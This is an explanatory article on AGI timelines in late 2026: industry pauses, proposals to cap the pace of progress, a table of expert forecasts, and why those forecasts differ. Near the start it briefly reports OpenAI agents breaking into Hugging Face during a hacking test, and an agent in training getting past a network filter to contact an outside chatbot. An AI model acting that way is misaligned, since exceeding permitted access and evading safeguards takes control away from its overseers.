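Companies and governments might also choose to go slower than they could. Kahn (2026) reported on 8 September, in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, that Pachocki wanted AI companies to slow down voluntarily and governments to impose mandatory safety rules. Four days later, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to having the evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

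OpenAI had already paused some of its work after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities in July. It announced in August that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. METR's time horizon has been doubling every four months, so a two-week pause hardly changes a forecast.

When OpenAI restricted research on Astra in August, the computing power it used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week, according to the company's figures. Increased use on other models made up for about 85% of the fall. Some of that work may have been less useful, but a rule that covers only the most advanced model will probably slow research overall much less than it slows work on that model.

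The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic wants a way to slow or pause development that companies in several countries could verify, because it thinks that if one company stopped alone, another would take the lead.

The second pause was broader. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use of tools for its most capable models until it had better safeguards. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters. But by December Zvi was comparing GPT-6.2 Astra with its rivals, so the pause did not delay newer models for long.

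A lasting limit on the pace could make much more difference. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider limiting how much capabilities may increase in a given period. If a rule allowed the time horizon to double only once a year, it would grow from the working week METR measured in September 2026 to a working year by the spring of 2032, instead of August 2028. The United States has no rule that strict in force. The accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September is voluntary and covers internal controls and outside auditors.

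## When do experts and forecasters expect AGI, and why do they disagree?

In late 2026, published forecasts for AGI, or something close to it, ranged from 2027 to the next century. Some forecasters disagree about how fast AI will improve, but others gave different dates because they were predicting different events, assumed different conditions, or made their forecasts a year or two apart.

The earliest dates come mainly from people who fear that humans will lose control of AI. Paul Christiano, who helped to invent a key technique for training ChatGPT and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, argues in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026) that AI is starting to automate AI research as it has already automated much of mathematics. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Zvi, 2026) reports that Patel sums up Christiano's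 forecast as a one-in-three chance that superintelligence capable of overthrowing a government will arrive within a year.

Patel also brought together Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a former Epoch AI researcher who expects AGI much later. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports their odds on a single event, so they are easier to compare than the other forecasts in the table.

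| Who | When stated | Event | Date or probability | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Nov 2026 | Superintelligence that could overthrow a government | 1 in 3 within a year | No slowdown |
| Lifland, Kokotajlo and colleagues | Nov 2026 | AI that beats the best human research team at AI research | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Legg | Sept 2026 | Minimal AGI | 50% by 2028 | None stated |
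| OpenAI | Sept 2026 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | A target, not a forecast |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | Aug 2028 | None |
| Hassabis | Oct 2026 | All human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 | None stated |
| Kokotajlo | Nov 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 | None stated |
| Erdil | Nov 2026 | The same | About 20% before 2029 | None stated |
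| Patel | Nov 2026 | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 | None stated |
| Marcus | Mid-2026 | All human cognitive abilities, and physical ones | Not this decade | None stated |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "First general AI system" | Oct 2032 | None |
| Karpathy | Oct 2025 | AI that can do any economically valuable task | About a decade away | None stated |
| Erdil | Nov 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 | None stated |
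| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters | Spring 2026 | Panel agrees that AI beats top professionals at desk work | Median 2047 | AGI arrives before 2100 |
| The institute's experts | Spring 2026 | The same | Median 2050 | The same |
| AI Impacts survey | Oct 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 50% by 2047 | No major disruption to science |
| AI Impacts survey | Oct 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every occupation | 50% by 2116 | The same |

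### The same year for different events

DeepMind co-founders Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis both now talk about 2028, but they agree less than their dates suggest. Legg is still "comfortable" with a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. In November he reportedly put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 above 50%. He expects full AGI, which would include the greatest human achievements, three to six years after minimal AGI, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. If minimal AGI arrived in 2028, full AGI would follow between 2031 and 2034.

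Hassabis uses "AGI" for something much closer to Legg's full version, since he requires a system that could have discovered general relativity. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) gives his latest estimate as 2028 or 2029. He therefore expects roughly the same event two to six years earlier than Legg does. He gave no probability, so it is unclear whether he thinks 2029 is nearly certain or just his best guess.

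The forecasting site Metaculus has two similarly named questions about when AGI will arrive. Their forecast dates are four years apart, and either could be quoted as "the Metaculus date for AGI". The easier question requires a single system that can pass a version of the Turing test, do well in a school mathematics exam and learn an old video game. The harder one adds a tougher Turing test and a robot that can put together a complicated model car.

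Zvi distinguishes AI that can take over AI research from AI that can do all white-collar work. Forecasters who expect an intelligence explosion think the first would lead to the second within months, while someone who expects no explosion could put them ten years apart.

### If nobody slows down

In their forecasts, Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down very much, and Christiano assumes no slowdown at all. Both also want a slowdown. If their warnings bring one about, AI will arrive later than the dates they gave, but it would be unfair to call their forecasts wrong for that reason.

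This also makes the forecasts harder to check. Suppose governments impose mild restrictions in 2027 and the year ends without an AI that can replace human researchers. The forecasters could say that their condition had not been met, and their critics could reply that the restrictions were too weak to matter. To avoid this dispute, forecasters would have to say in advance how much of a slowdown counts, and a two-week pause like OpenAI's in August surely should not count.

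### Tasks or occupations?

AI Impacts has run several surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. In October 2023, it surveyed 2,778 of them, asking some when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines could do the same for every occupation. The combined forecast was an even chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. In a newer round, carried out in December 2024 and published in 2026, the dates were again decades apart.

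Taken literally, the answers contradict each other. An occupation consists of tasks. A surgeon, for example, examines patients, makes incisions and explains risks. Machines that could do every task could therefore do every occupation, yet the researchers' forecast for occupations was 69 years later than their forecast for tasks. The two groups were random samples of the same researchers, so a difference in pessimism between them is very unlikely to explain the gap.

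The order of the questions may explain some of the gap. Before people gave a date for all occupations, they had to give dates for several particular jobs and name one they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just been thinking about judges or priests may well give a later date than someone thinking about "tasks" in general. It is hard to say which date is closer to what researchers believe.

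Smaller changes in wording also affect forecasts. AI Impacts has found that people give earlier dates when asked for the year in which the chance reaches 50% than when asked how likely the event is within, say, 20 years. So a headline saying that AI researchers expect human-level AI by 2047 is accurate, but one saying 2116 would be almost as accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute also defines AGI in terms of occupations, which may be one reason its panel's dates are so late.

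### Trend models and panels

The forecasters at the AI Futures Project, including Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, mostly extend trends. They used to rely on METR's time horizons, but *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) lists two large weaknesses of that approach. Nobody knows how long a time horizon would have to be before a company could do without human programmers, or whether any length would be enough. People also disagree about whether the trend will speed up, and this can change the forecast date enormously.

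By August 2026 they preferred coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. They subtract one from it, because an uplift of one means AI makes no difference, and work out how quickly the remainder doubles. As a hypothetical example, if AI made engineers 1.5 times as fast and the extra 0.5 doubled every six months, engineers would be twice as fast after six months, three times as fast after a year and nine times as fast after two years. The forecasters still have to decide what uplift would count as full automation, so this method only partly avoids the first weakness.

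In November they used several methods to estimate when AI would outperform the best human researchers at AI research. Extrapolating the growth in AI's "research taste", its ability to choose worthwhile experiments, gave July or September 2027. Extrapolating the uplift that engineers report gave mid-2028. Their full model gave February 2027 once they required it to match METR's finding that AI had sped up Anthropic's progress, which they read as a speedup of about 1.7 times.

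These dates are within about a year and a half of each other, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because several of the methods use data from Anthropic, and the forecasters say that the METR report influenced them more than anything else. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November. The surprise may mean that AI is improving faster than expected, that METR's estimate is too high, or that the model is poor. Anyone who trusted the model in August has some reason to lean towards the lower end of METR's range. The forecasters looked for faults in their model, but they call that analysis highly preliminary.

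People on panels like the Forecasting Research Institute's can use their judgement about things that charts don't show, such as whether continual learning needs a new idea. But their answers go out of date. The institute questioned its experts in April and May 2026, before GPT-6 Astra and METR's November report. That timing may explain some of the gap between 2027 and 2050, especially as the institute has found that its experts tend to underestimate progress on benchmarks.

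A trend is most useful for predicting events that resemble the data behind it. Records of how AI helps programmers at Anthropic are fairly good evidence about when AI might take over programming there. They are much weaker evidence about when AI will outperform the best lawyers and head teachers, and for those jobs a panel's judgement may be no worse than extrapolating from the records.

### Who has changed their mind?

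Most people who changed their forecasts in 2026 moved them earlier. Zvi reports that Lifland's median for an AI that outperforms the best human researchers went from about 2030 to 2027, and thinks much of this change should have come months before the METR report. Dwarkesh Patel once told the Limitless Podcast that there was a 60% chance of AGI by 2040. By November 2026 he was predicting AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap* (2026).

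Hassabis told the *Wall Street Journal* in October, "I'm updating nearer and nearer." His estimate did move nearer in 2026, but only back to where it started. In January 2025 he thought AGI was three to five years away, which meant 2028 to 2030 (Kantrowitz 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*). By June he gave it a 50% chance within five to ten years, in an interview covered by Yeniçağ's *Nobel ödüllü Google Deepmind CEO'su Demis Hassabis'ten kritik yapay genel zeka öngörüsü*. In January 2026 he still said five to ten years, and around the end of May he said 2030, give or take a year. Marcus compared the last two statements and agreed with the January one.

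In April, between those two statements, Hassabis said his view had not changed since 2010, when Legg predicted AGI would take 20 years. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* quotes him as saying, "I think we're pretty much on track." His own dates had moved by several years in each direction during the previous fifteen months. Tom's Guide attributes part of his new confidence to progress with AI agents. But in April he still thought AGI needed several major advances, so a date of 2028 leaves very little time for them.

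Kokotajlo and his colleagues have also moved their forecasts both later and earlier. Their December 2025 model put the full automation of coding three to five years later than their previous one, mainly because they expected less help from AI before that point (*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, 2025). *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026), a Japanese article, gives the new model's typical dates as May 2031 for automated coding and July 2034 for superintelligence. Kokotajlo himself never expected superintelligence as late as 2034, and reports that he did probably came from the model's date. By April 2026 his own median for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to the middle of 2028, according to Kokotajlo and colleagues, and in November he expected superintelligence in 2027.

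Erdil has changed his forecast more than any of them. In a written discussion in November 2023, he, Kokotajlo and the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra gave their medians for AI that could do 99% of fully remote jobs. Kokotajlo's was four years away, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40. Erdil's median for full automation, which is probably harder to achieve, is now 2040, more than twenty years earlier than his 2023 median for remote jobs.

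Forecasts in large surveys have moved earlier too. Between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for machines that can do every task moved from 2060 to 2047.

Legg has given AGI an even chance of arriving by 2028 since at least 2011, according to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Chief Predicts Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Achieved* (2023). After reading Ray Kurzweil in 2001, he came to believe that computing power and data would grow exponentially for decades and that researchers would find algorithms to use them. His date was 17 years away in 2011 and is less than two years away now, unlike forecasts that always put AGI twenty years in the future.

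### What forecasters stand to gain

People who raise money to build AGI have a reason to say that it is near. Investors are more likely to pay for a data centre if they think it will soon run something as capable as a person, and ambitious engineers want to work where that might happen. Hassabis has admitted to another motive, saying that he used some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AGI more seriously. That may be a public service, but it makes his tone a poor guide to what he expects.

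A company's spending is one check on whether its leaders believe their own forecasts. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told Dwarkesh Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* that a "country of geniuses in a data center" is a few years away, and that he is 90% sure it will exist within ten years. Zvi (2026) notes in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* that Anthropic's actions do not fully reflect this optimism, but adds that a fast-growing company can ruin itself by investing too much.

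A simple example supports Zvi's second point. Suppose a company thinks there is a 60% chance that it will earn $100 billion next year and a 40% chance that it will earn only $30 billion. If it commits to buying $80 billion of computing power, it has a 40% chance of being unable to pay. A sensible manager would buy far less, even though she thinks earning $100 billion is more likely. Cautious spending is therefore only weak evidence that a company doesn't believe its forecasts.

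People who warn about AI have interests too. Charities that work on the dangers of AI probably find it easier to attract attention and donations when the danger seems close. Mother Jones describes the people behind the most alarming forecasts as a small world, in which Christiano is married to Cotra, who now works at METR. Several of them became more worried in the same few weeks, largely because of the same report, so their agreement should count for less than if they had reached the same view separately. But Christiano helps govern an AI company's foundation and still wants to slow the industry down, which is hard to explain by financial self-interest.

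Sceptics also have something to lose. Marcus's post ruling out AGI this decade ends with a request to subscribe to his newsletter. Yann LeCun's company is developing an alternative to language models, so he needs investors to share his doubts about them. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, is best known for an essay arguing that AI is a "normal technology", an idea that a sudden leap in AI would damage. To his credit, he says what would change his mind. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), published in AI as Normal Technology, he writes that his framework is correct "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for example through AI that improves itself.

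A forecaster's motives are a reason to put less trust in a date given without an argument, but they don't show that an argument is wrong. It helps to ask whether the person would have said the same thing whatever they believed. Legg works for a company that would benefit from excitement about AGI, yet in September he said it was premature to declare that AGI had arrived, just after executives at Nvidia and OpenAI had done so. Erdil co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that makes training tasks for AI agents, yet he gives one of the later dates in the table. Both statements deserve a little more weight because they don't obviously serve the speaker's interests.

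### How far apart are Kokotajlo and Erdil?

Kokotajlo's headline date for superintelligence is 2027, while Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Patel found that they agreed about more than he had expected. He reports that Erdil sees about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%.

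That leaves a real disagreement of at least 30 percentage points, but it is much smaller than 13 years suggests, and both men think the chance is high enough that the world needs a plan. The rest of the 13 years comes partly from the two forecasts being about different events. Erdil has compared AI's arrival to the Industrial Revolution, which he thinks happened because many things changed together, not just because people had more horsepower. In his view, very clever AI would be only one of the things needed to transform the economy, so he can take an intelligence explosion before 2029 seriously and still expect full automation to take much longer.

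Whether such an AI appears by the end of 2028 will favour one forecast over the other, but it will not settle the disagreement or show that either forecast was unreasonable. Suppose Kokotajlo puts the chance at 60%, against Erdil's 20%, and a reader starts by trusting the two men equally. If no such AI has appeared by then, she should trust Erdil twice as much as Kokotajlo, because he gave that outcome 80% and Kokotajlo gave it 40%. If one has appeared, she should trust Kokotajlo three times as much as Erdil.

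Some evidence will come before then. Erdil, the more cautious of the two, expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the large online shop Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. If it can't, even the more cautious forecast will have been too optimistic.

Anthropic and one of its critics disagree much more widely. In 2025 the company told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", with the intellectual abilities of Nobel prizewinners in most fields, by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restates this prediction in a form that people can check and gives it about a 6% chance of coming true. This disagreement will be resolved within months, unlike the one between Kokotajlo and Erdil.
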